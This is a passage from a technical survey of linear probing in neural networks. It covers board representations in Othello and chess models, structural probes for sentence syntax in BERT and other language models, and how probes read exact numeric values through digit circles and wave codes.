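They also trained a network on two copies of standard Othello, one of which had its move tokens scrambled. The probe directions for the two copies looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After the best rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, while random directions reached only 0.68 under the same procedure. The network's internal layout of the board therefore seems to come from the game's structure rather than from its tokens.

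### Shared parts for squares and labels

An ordinary linear probe learns a separate direction for each square and label, 192 in all. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a probe that builds these directions from one vector $r_s$ per square and one vector $f_c$ per label. It first turns the activation into a small matrix $B$ by taking weighted sums, and then scores label $c$ on square $s$ as

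$$r_s^\top B f_c$$

Take a board with only two squares, D3 and E3, and let $r_{D3} = (1,0)$ and $r_{E3} = (0,1)$. In the label vectors, let the first number separate occupied from empty and the second separate mine from yours, so that mine is $(1,1)$, yours is $(1,-1)$ and empty is $(-1,0)$. If D3 is mine and E3 is yours, then

$$B = r_{D3}f_{\text{mine}}^\top + r_{E3}f_{\text{yours}}^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

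To read D3, the probe multiplies the first row, $(1,1)$, by each label vector. The scores are 2 for mine, 0 for yours and −1 for empty, so it labels D3 "mine". The second row gives "yours" for E3 in the same way. Every score is a weighted sum of the activation, so this is a linear probe whose directions must share components.

On Othello-GPT, a probe with square vectors of 52 numbers and label vectors of two numbers reached 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. When the researchers compressed the ordinary probe to about the same size without the shared parts, its accuracy fell to 85%.

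The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors closest to each square's vector belong to neighbouring squares. Row and column distances explain 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24% when the researchers replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors. They claim only that the network's linear directions can be factored into squares and labels, not that the network itself multiplies the two.

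### The network trained on human games

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the techniques that had recovered a board from the random-game network gave poor results on the network Li and colleagues trained on expert human games. Karvonen gives no figures and doesn't say which labels the probes used. If the labels were black, white and empty, a linear probe's failure on the expert-game network is no more conclusive than it was on the random-game network.

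A network trained on strategic play might rely less on an exact representation of the board. Karvonen suspected a simpler cause, which was that 132,921 games were too few. Baldwin's work gives this some support. He trained a network on 5 million games in which players chose the legal move nearest to one particular corner 80% of the time. Linear probes still recovered the board accurately, so a strong bias in the moves does not by itself prevent a linear encoding. Nobody seems to have settled the question by training on millions of human Othello games, but Karvonen did something similar with chess.

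### Karvonen's chess networks

Karvonen trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks learned to predict the usual text record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, without being given the board or the rules. After training, 99.6% of the smaller network's moves and 99.8% of the larger one's were legal. Memorisation can't explain this, because all 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

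A linear probe assigned each square to one of 13 classes: empty, or one of six piece types for either player. Karvonen trained one set of probes on positions with white to move and another on positions with black to move. He used 10,000 games to train the probes and another 10,000 to test them. The best probes got 99.6% of squares right in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks.

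Empty squares are easy to identify and could inflate these scores, but the probes' F1 scores were also above 0.97 for every type of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 in the untrained networks. A commenter on *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen's earlier post about the project, noted that with 99.2% accuracy per square, only half of the positions might be entirely correct. At 99.6%, boards have 0.26 wrong squares on average, so at least 74% of them have none.

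In the technical notes of the same post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) reports that a linear probe for white and black labels scored 86% when trained on all moves, but doesn't name the network. Separate probes for each side scored 98.0% to 99.2% on three trained networks and about 71% on untrained ones.

An accuracy of 86% is worse than it looks, because a probe can score 81% while guessing every piece's colour at random. If 24 pieces remain on the board and the probe identifies every empty square and every piece type, it will get 12 of the 64 squares wrong on average. Real probes can do better than chance on colour because a piece's square is a clue to its colour, especially early in the game.

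Karvonen split the positions by turn, so the 99.6% doesn't favour either set of labels. The evidence for a relative encoding is the drop to 86% when one probe has to cover both turns. If the network used two unrelated directions for the two turns, a single probe could add them together and read the colour on every move. The drop therefore suggests that the two directions conflict, as they would if the network stored ownership.

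Crowding could also explain part of the drop, since 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares already require 768 directions in a space of 512 dimensions. In Othello, Nanda applied one side's probe to the other side's turns and swapped the answers. The same test in chess would help separate these explanations, but Karvonen does not report one.

Some support comes from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without board labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features, which researchers then try to interpret. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 of them on each of two networks, a chess model and Othello-GPT. The features they could interpret usually described the board from the side of the player to move, such as "my king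 is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". However, their measurements used only positions before white's moves, where the two descriptions coincide, so we can't tell from their scores how general the pattern is.

### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen also tested whether the chess networks use their internal board. He picked a piece that a network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream at several layers. He didn't change the text of the game. If the network used its internal board, its next moves should have been legal on a board without that pawn. The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions, with five moves sampled in each.

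| Test | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original board, no edit | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Board without the piece, no edit | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Board without the piece, after the edit | 90.4 | 92.0 |

The unedited networks still score about 41% on the changed board because some sampled moves use other pieces. In one example, the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength for each move separately, about 98% of moves were legal, but this is an upper bound because he chose the strength by looking at the result.

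Edits to a single layer worked best in the middle of the network, as in Othello. In the 8-layer network, an edit after layer 5 gave 85.5% legal moves, while one after layer 8 gave 42.5%, about the same as no edit. The experiment is good evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board, but it can't distinguish between the two sets of labels, because both label a deleted piece's square as empty.

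Human games also contain a variable that random games lack, the skill of the players. A linear probe on the 16-layer network distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen computed the average difference in activations between high-skill and low-skill games and added it to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe had classed 99.4% of such openings as low-skill play, so the network may have been imitating weak players before the edit.

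### Chess networks with readable colours

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* contains the main evidence against a general need for relative labels. Its 12-layer chess networks were trained on moves written as pairs of squares, such as e2e4. A single linear probe on the last layer covered both players' turns, and its labels were always white and black. The table shows the results for networks trained only to predict the next token. The last column leaves out empty squares unless the probe wrongly predicted a piece there.

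| Training games | All squares (%) | Squares with pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2 | 60.1 |
| 2 million random | 91.8 | 78.6 |
| 10 million random | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| 500,000 human | 90.1 | 74.7 |
| 8 million by chess programs | 96.4 | 88.6 |
| 16 million human | 97.0 | 91.8 |

A probe that is right on 92% of the squares with pieces must identify most of their colours correctly, so these networks encode absolute colour linearly to a large extent. The researchers call their accuracies comparable to Karvonen's, which is generous for the networks in the table, since the probe on the best one still gets 3% of squares wrong, against 0.4% for Karvonen's. Other networks in the study reached 98% to 100%, but the researchers trained those together with their probes, which pushes a network to make the labels readable. They didn't train relative probes on the same networks, so we can't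 tell which labels would have done better.

Chess pieces keep their colour, so a network can copy a piece's colour from the move that brought it to its square, since White makes the odd-numbered moves and Black the even-numbered ones. This doesn't explain why Karvonen's probe reached only 86%. Possible reasons are that his networks were narrower and read single characters, and that he may have probed a different layer.

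These chess networks may also not use the absolute board. The researchers played legal moves chosen to make the probe's board as wrong as possible, until the network made an illegal move. In networks trained on the three largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of those illegal moves were legal on the probe's board, so most of them contradicted that board too. However, the probe read only the last layer, where edits to the board had no effect in Othello either. An earlier layer might have given a different result.

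The table also fits Karvonen's view that the Othello network trained on human games had seen too few games. Probes read the board more accurately from a network trained on 500,000 human games than from one trained on 500,000 random games, though human positions may be easier to predict. Training on more random games raised the accuracy considerably.

### Go

There is much less evidence from Go. Nanda cites an observation by Haoxing Du, who studied the inner workings of a Go-playing network, but no one seems to have published a comparison of linear probes using both sets of labels.

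Many Go networks are also a poor test because, unlike Othello-GPT, they are given the board relative to the current player. AlphaGo Zero, for example, receives separate grids for the current player's stones and the opponent's, so a relative encoding inside the network could be left over from its input. The designers also added a grid for the colour to play, because white receives extra points for moving second and the stone grids don't show those points. Which colour is to play therefore affects the chance of winning even when the relative board is the same.

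### Why the relative form recurs

Karvonen guesses that his network learned one "program" for choosing a move and reuses it for both players. For Othello, the symmetry between the two players makes this possible. Let $B$ be the board with black discs as +1, white discs as −1 and empty squares as 0, let $p$ be +1 or −1 for the turn, and let $L(B,p)$ be the set of legal moves. Swapping all the colours and the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged:

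$$L(-B,-p) = L(B,p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad L(B,p) = L(pB,\,1)$$

The product $pB$ is the relative board. With a black-and-white board, the network would need two versions of each neuron that detects a capturable line, or some other way to account for whose turn it is.

In chess, white pawns move up the board and black pawns move down, so swapping the colours preserves the rules only if the board is also turned upside down. A network can use the same "my knight on e4" detector for both players, but with "my pawn on e4" the network also needs to track whose turn it is to work out which way the pawn moves. Relative labels therefore simplify the computation less in chess than in Othello, which might be one reason why absolute colours remain readable in some chess networks.

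The variants that Chawla and colleagues trained on can't test this explanation, because both players follow the same rules in each. A better test would be a variant where black has to capture discs as usual, while white may play next to any white disc. The two players would then need different detectors, and the relative board would have no obvious advantage. If linear probes for mine and yours still beat those for black and white by 25 points, something other than symmetry would have to explain it, perhaps the way attention heads pick out every second move.

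## Which measure of sentence structure can be read linearly?

Like an Othello board, a sentence can be described in more than one way. Researchers who probe language models for grammar have tried different measures of the distance between words and different rules for drawing a sentence's structure, and the scores changed each time, sometimes considerably. The studies described here also include a proof that one target suits vectors much better than another. None of them overturned an earlier published claim that the structure was missing.

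### Trees and distances

Linguists often describe a sentence with a dependency tree, in which every word except one attaches to another word, its head. In "Anna gave Ben yellow flowers", "gave" is the root, the one word without a head. "Anna", "Ben" and "flowers" attach to it as subject, indirect object and object, and "yellow" attaches to "flowers". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Ben" and "yellow" are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, because the path runs through "gave" and "flowers".

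Tracking such distances can help a model predict words. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method described below, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away.

The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, since two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. The distances don't show which of two linked words is the head.

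### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, made these distances the target of a probe. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations of two words at the same layer, the probe learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d(i,j)$$

where $d$ is the tree distance and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Training adjusts $B$ to reduce the average absolute difference between the two sides over all pairs of words in a collection of parsed newspaper sentences. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence. To recover a tree from the predicted distances, the researchers connect all the words using the links with the smallest total length, which form a minimum spanning tree.

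They tested ELMo and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The table gives the percentage of correct links in the recovered trees and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after an untrained layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
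| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

ELMo's trained layer beats the untrained one by 17 points. A second probe predicts each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of $Bh_i$. Depth gives the direction of each link, which the first probe does not. On layer 16 of BERT-large, the depth probe found the root of 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the untrained layer. The trees did not improve when $B$ could output more than 64 or 128 numbers, so tree structure takes up only a small part of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions.

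The structural probe squares the output of the linear map $B$, so it isn't strictly a linear probe. It needs some nonlinear step, because no weighted sum of two words' activations can equal their tree distance. Within one sentence, a weighted sum adds a score for the first word of a pair to a score for the second. The pairs yellow–flowers and gave–Anna would then have the same total as yellow–Anna and gave–flowers, because both totals contain the same four scores. But the true distances add up to 1 + 1 = 2 for the first two pairs and 3 + 1 = 4 for the other two.

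Hewitt and Manning therefore claim that a single linear map leads to a space in which squared distances match the tree. Squaring the distances adds no weights to fit, much like multiplying by turn parity in Othello. Hewitt and Manning did not edit the activations to test whether the models use the tree.

### Why the distance has to be squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances consistently worked better than ordinary ones, but they published no scores for the ordinary version and left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues explained it with a short proof in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019).

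Ordinary distances can't equal tree distances in the example. If they did, "gave" would be 1 unit from both "Anna" and "Ben", and those two would be 2 units apart. "Gave" would then have to lie exactly halfway along the straight line between them, with "Ben" directly opposite "Anna". By the same argument, "flowers" would also be directly opposite "Anna". "Ben" and "flowers" would then be at the same point, although they should be 2 units apart. Any word with three links causes this contradiction, in any number of dimensions, so ordinary distances can equal tree distances only when the tree is a simple chain.

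Squared distances can match any tree. We give each link its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and place every word one unit from its head along that direction:

| Word | Position | Squared distance from "Anna" | Ordinary distance from "Anna" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Anna | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |
| flowers | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |
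| yellow | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.73 |

The path from "Anna" to "yellow" has three perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For every pair of words, the squared distance likewise equals the number of links between them. A sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ links, so it needs at most $n-1$ dimensions.

Coenen and colleagues also prove that no power below 2 works for all trees. Three dependents at distance 1 from their head and equally far from one another can be at most √3, or about 1.73, apart. As the number of dependents grows, this maximum shrinks towards √2, which must be squared to give the required distance of 2. Higher powers also allow exact solutions, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple way to describe them.

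A network could use random directions instead of exactly perpendicular ones, because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With random steps of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, the squared distances would typically be within about 4% of the tree distances. The squared length of a single link should be 1, but Coenen and colleagues measured averages in BERT from about 1.2 to about 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

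If a network arranges words in this way, the ordinary distance between them is the square root of the tree distance. Only affine changes are always harmless to a linear readout, and taking a square root isn't one, so a probe that matched ordinary distances to the tree would fit worse. Suppose tree distances from 1 to 10 are equally common and the probe can only rescale the square roots. The best least-squares fit then puts linked words 2.6 units apart instead of 1, and words separated by ten links 8.2 units apart instead of 10.

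Even so, the wrong measure would distort the distances but keep their order, so it would still give the same minimum spanning tree. A linear probe for black and white discs, by contrast, learns almost nothing about colour. Hewitt and Manning make the same point about order, and never treated the weaker fit of ordinary distances as evidence that anything was missing.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of distance. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) trained a matrix of the same form as the structural probe's, but to get the spanning tree right rather than the individual distances. In English, this matrix beat the structural probe by 11.1 points on correct links but scored lower on distance correlation.

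### Two ways to draw the tree

Linguists also disagree about which words a tree should link. In "Anna ran from Ben", the Universal Dependencies (UD) scheme attaches "Ben" to "ran" and "from" to "Ben", because it favours direct links between content words. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) attaches "from" to "ran" and "Ben" to "from". The distance between "ran" and "Ben" is 1 under UD and 2 under SUD, while the distance between "from" and "Ben" is 1 under both. Since the two pairs have the same UD distance but different SUD distances, no formula can convert a pair's UD distance into its SUD distance.

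Hewitt and Manning had hoped that predicting distances would make such choices less important, since the tree's overall shape stays roughly the same. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues checked this in 13 languages in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020). They combined the distance and depth probes to recover directed trees from ELMo and multilingual BERT, and counted how many words the probes attached to the right head.

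On average, BERT's activations matched UD better than SUD, by 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points for a weighted average of all layers. For Italian and Japanese, UD's advantage exceeded 10 points in the best layers. For Basque, Turkish and Finnish, the activations tended to match SUD better, mainly in the first four and last two layers, but the difference nearly disappeared in the layers where the probes worked best.

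These results could mean that the models organise sentences as UD does, or that UD trees are easier for this probe. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.91 links in height compared with 4.20 for UD. The more height a language gains under SUD, the larger UD's advantage tends to be (a correlation of 0.82). Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on top of BERT, which did about equally well on both schemes, attaching 89.9% of words correctly for UD and 89.6% for SUD. So SUD is not harder to learn in general, but the structural probe may have particular trouble with tall trees.

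The two schemes give different scores for the same activations. In Russian, for example, the probe got 71% of attachments right under UD and 69% under SUD. A researcher who had tried only SUD would still have found sentence structure, but would have reported it as somewhat weaker in most languages.

### Letting the categories emerge

Instead of choosing between schemes, a researcher can give the probe less guidance. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained probes on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dependency links two words, without naming the type of dependency. The probe has to answer by way of $N = 32$ hidden classes:

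$$P(\text{yes}\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a set of features that the probe computes from the activations, $W_i$ holds the weights of class $i$, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The probe outputs "yes" if any one class scores high. Two extra terms in the training loss encourage the probe to use many classes overall but to assign each example clearly to one. These classes can then be compared with the linguists' categories.

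The table gives the agreement with those categories for BERT-large, on a scale (F1) where 1 means identical groupings.

| Categories | Named entities | Dependency types |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the linguists' labels | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Classes that emerged | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Everything in one class | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The emergent classes reproduced some familiar distinctions. ELMo's separated people from other named entities (F1 of 0.81), and BERT's separated dates (0.70). The classes also drew new distinctions, such as one between small numbers and those above about seven. Both models grouped small cardinals such as "three" with small ordinals such as "third", which linguists put in separate categories. For dependencies, the classes grouped related types, such as the arguments of a verb.

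A probe trained on the usual dependency labels can thus score well even though those labels poorly match the most prominent groupings in the activations. The 0.22 is also not good evidence that BERT lacks the linguists' categories, since the supervised probe reached 0.84 on them. Michael and colleagues describe their test as specific but low in power, meaning that a familiar category's emergence is strong evidence that the model encodes it, but the model may also encode categories that don't emerge.

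### The type and direction of a relation

The structural probe's distances can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because both nouns are one link from the verb in each. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added the type of link as a second target. In their polar probe, the distance between two words still shows whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other shows the type of link.

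*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, credits the idea that such differences encode relations to a 2020 paper by Chi and colleagues. To test this idea, the polar probe learns one matrix $B$ with two goals. The first, shared with the structural probe, is to match tree distances. The second is to make the vectors $B(h_i-h_j)$ parallel for links of the same type and perpendicular for links of different types. The vectors of each type are then averaged to give a prototype. The probe assigns a new link to the prototype with the most similar direction, and the sign of the similarity shows which word is the head.

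Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how reliably two links of the same type were closer in direction than two links of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe averaged 95%, the raw activations 80%, the structural probe 74%, and a polar probe on an untrained model 50%. The structural probe scored lower than the raw activations, so training for distance alone apparently discards some information about type. At layer 16, the polar probe got both the link and its type right for 70.2% of words in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. On Llama-2, this was nearly twice the structural probe's score, and the polar probe found the links themselves about as well as the structural probe did.

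The polar probe can't meet both of its goals exactly. In "small yellow flowers", both adjectives have the same relation to "flowers". If both links have length 1 and point the same way, "small" and "yellow" must be at the same point, although their tree distance is 2. The perpendicular links in the proof avoid this, but only by giving two links of the same type different directions. The polar probe must therefore compromise, though its scores suggest that this reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary text.

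The rise from 74% to 95% resembles the Othello result because a new target revealed information that an earlier probe had missed. But Hewitt and Manning had never trained their probe to find relation types or claimed that they were absent, and the 2024 paper describes the question as open. Coenen and colleagues had already found relation types elsewhere in BERT in 2019. A linear classifier given all the attention weights between two linked words picked the right one of 30 types 71.9% of the time.

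### Do the probes rely on word meaning?

A probe could recover many links without using grammar, by learning that words like "yellow" usually go with words like "flowers". Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary test sentences with invented words that had suitable endings, so the trees stayed the same. The probes were trained only on normal sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argue that probes relying on grammar alone should do equally well on the nonsense.

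All of them did worse on the nonsense sentences. For the probe trained to get the spanning tree right, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), though BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe lost more of its advantage. On BERT, its correlation with the true distances had been 0.078 above that of a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for the sentence's length. This lead shrank to 0.037. On RoBERTa it shrank from 0.074 to 0.017, and on GPT-2 the probe scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

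Hall Maudslay and Cotterell firmly conclude that probe scores on normal text can't establish how much grammar a model encodes. They do not conclude that the models lack grammar, since the probes may have learned to use clues from meaning in their training sentences, and the models may handle invented words badly. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but that would require more invented words than were available. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that undirected trees without labels are an easy target. Five words allow only 125 such trees, but over a billion if each link has a direction and one of 36 labels.

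Later work suggests that word order affects the probes' accuracy more than improbable wording does. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that a word's predictability to the model had little effect on accuracy. This doesn't contradict the nonsense test, because an unexpected real word still has a known meaning and part of speech. The distance between linked words mattered much more. In simple sentences, putting three words between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 points. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes often linked the verb to "cat", the noun next to it. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree, which supports the suspicion that SUD's taller trees are harder for the probe itself.

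*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy et al., 2026) scored about 40 grammatical relations separately. In five models, two factors explained most of the differences between relations: how far apart the linked words usually are, and how varied the head words are. The probe recovered fixed expressions best and links between whole clauses worst. Frequency mattered less. Clauses introduced by words such as "because" are about as common in the data as some relations the probe recovers well, but they scored far lower.

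The influence of varied head words fits the criticism that the probes depend partly on vocabulary. But Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. That model could still learn which words tend to occur together, yet it showed none of the patterns, so word associations alone can't explain them.

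## Why did probes misread numbers until the target changed?

A language model that adds 132 and 238 correctly has to represent both numbers exactly, at least for a few layers. Yet linear probes trained to read a number's value from the activations recovered only its rough size. Later probes recovered the exact number by predicting its digits, or waves that repeat every few numbers.

### Rough size without the exact figure

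Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number because they worried that regression on the raw values would fail over such a wide range. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half came within 1% of the number. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units did no better. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might use a stronger nonlinear encoding or might not store numbers precisely.

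A probe's output can correlate highly with the correct numbers and still be imprecise. For numbers from 0 to 999, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.999 would have a typical error of about 9, and rounding its output would give the right number about 4% of the time.

A high correlation is also easy to get in this dataset, because every length from 2 to 10 digits is equally common. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, the digit count alone explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. The probe on the first layer seems to have relied mostly on length, since it gave similar predictions for numbers with the same number of digits. Length doesn't explain all of the probes' performance, though, because they did worse when Zhu and colleagues trained them to predict a random number of the same length.

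The nonlinear probe's failure is more surprising, because in Othello the nonlinear probe had at least shown that the information was there. Here, the choice of target probably kept both kinds of probe from finding it. For a number near 5,000, changing the last digit by one changes the logarithm by only about 0.0003, so getting that digit wrong barely increases the training loss.

### Mistakes that follow the digits

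The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. Levy and Geva (2024) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that wrong answers like 633 or 823 are more likely than closer ones like 831 or 834. If a model added noisy quantities on a number line, its wrong answers should mostly be close. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit.

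Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. The model got 8% of the pairs wrong when the hundreds differed, 3% when the tens differed and 6% when the units differed, even though 121 and 221 are much easier to tell apart on a number line than 121 and 122. They took these patterns as a hint that the model stores digits separately, and changed the target of their probes to match.

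### A circle for each digit

Their target places the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. For a digit $d$, the probe has to predict two numbers,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

Each probe is an ordinary linear regression on the activation. To read the digit, one calculates the angle of the predicted point, divides it by 36 degrees and rounds. The table shows this calculation for 409, using made-up, noisy probe outputs.

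| Digit | Target | Probe output | Angle | Angle ÷ 36° | Digit read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds: 4 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.70, 0.60) | 139° | 3.9 | 4 |
| Tens: 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.90, −0.20) | 347° | 9.7 | 10, which is 0 |
| Units: 9 | (0.81, −0.59) | (0.70, −0.60) | 319° | 8.9 | 9 |

When the digits are spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle, 9 sits at 324 degrees, one step from both 8 and 0. This suits counting, where the last digit goes from 9 to 0 between 409 and 410. If the target were the plain digit, that step would be a jump of 9, the largest possible.

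The cosine and sine are not affine functions of the digit, so a linear probe's success can depend on whether it is trained to predict the digit or its cosine and sine. Suppose a network stores a digit perfectly on a circle. The best linear probe for the digit's value, 0 to 9, then reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.63. It predicts 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 5.5 for both 5 and 9.

A softmax probe with ten labels avoids this problem, just as one with seven labels can identify weekdays on a circle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses both of these linear alternatives, the circular probe, and a nonlinear probe.

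Levy and Geva trained their probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. From layer 3 onwards, the circular probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time on average in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When the target placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions, the probes were right less than 1% of the time.

That comparison is unfair because neighbouring numbers on the large circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. The other bases give better evidence, since digits in base 9 or 11 need about the same precision as decimal digits. Yet accuracy in bases other than 10 was typically at most 20%, though it was somewhat higher in base 5. The models therefore seem to encode decimal digits better than digits in other bases.

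In Mistral this could simply reflect the input, which has a separate token for each digit. Llama 3 represents every number up to 999 as a single token, so its input does not split 409 into 4, 0 and 9.

Switching the probes' target to digits mattered more than using the circle. Levy and Geva also trained ordinary linear probes, which showed similar trends but were less accurate.

To test whether Llama 3 uses the digits, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle after layer 3. Flipping the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Editing along a single value direction, as Zhu and colleagues had done, produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit circles clearly affect the answer.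 Levy and Geva suggest that most edits missed the exact number because the model may hold other copies of it or may pass on some of the information before layer 3.

### Waves instead of digits

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, disputed the idea that models store numbers imprecisely. They studied the starting vectors that models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families assign to the tokens 0 to 999. Each model has only one such vector per number, so a probe tested on unseen numbers can't have memorised their vectors and can succeed only by learning a pattern that holds across the whole set.

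Their probe gives every integer $i$ a fixed code $s_i$, a list of sine and cosine values at different frequencies. It then scores each integer by how well its code matches the vector $x$:

$$\text{score}_i = (W_{\text{out}}\,s_i)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

The probe learns the two matrices in training and predicts the integer with the highest score. It recovered the exact number with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model, and it consistently beat linear regression on the value, regression on the logarithm, and a version of the probe that used binary digits as codes. Its accuracy fell to zero when Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the numbers, so the wave codes cannot produce the result by themselves.

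The exception was OLMo 2 32B, on which the wave probe did poorly even though the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Its vectors show little of the wave pattern, so it presumably stores numbers in some other way. Anyone who tested only this model with this probe could have repeated the original mistake, despite using a more sophisticated target.

How well the vectors fit the pattern also affects arithmetic. In a small Llama 3 model, the probe misread just four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four vectors until the probe read them correctly, without training the model. The model's error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

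The pattern persists beyond the starting vectors. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) probed every layer of six models on sentences about times, medicine, cooking and arithmetic. Their wave probes identified unseen numbers with over 90% accuracy in most cases, though accuracy tended to drop in the first and last layers. Probes trained only on bare arithmetic didn't work well on ordinary sentences, while probes trained on sentences worked on both. A probe with the right target could therefore still score poorly if it was trained on the wrong examples.

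A wave can be visible in number vectors even when a probe can't read anything from it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM's number vectors had the stronger wave with period 10, but a linear probe for the last digit scored no better than chance on them. On the transformer's vectors, the probe scored 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

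A strong wave means the average vectors for the ten last digits lie far apart, but individual numbers can still scatter so widely around those averages that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues prove that the wave is necessary for a linear probe to beat chance but not sufficient. The same wave appears in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no network involved.

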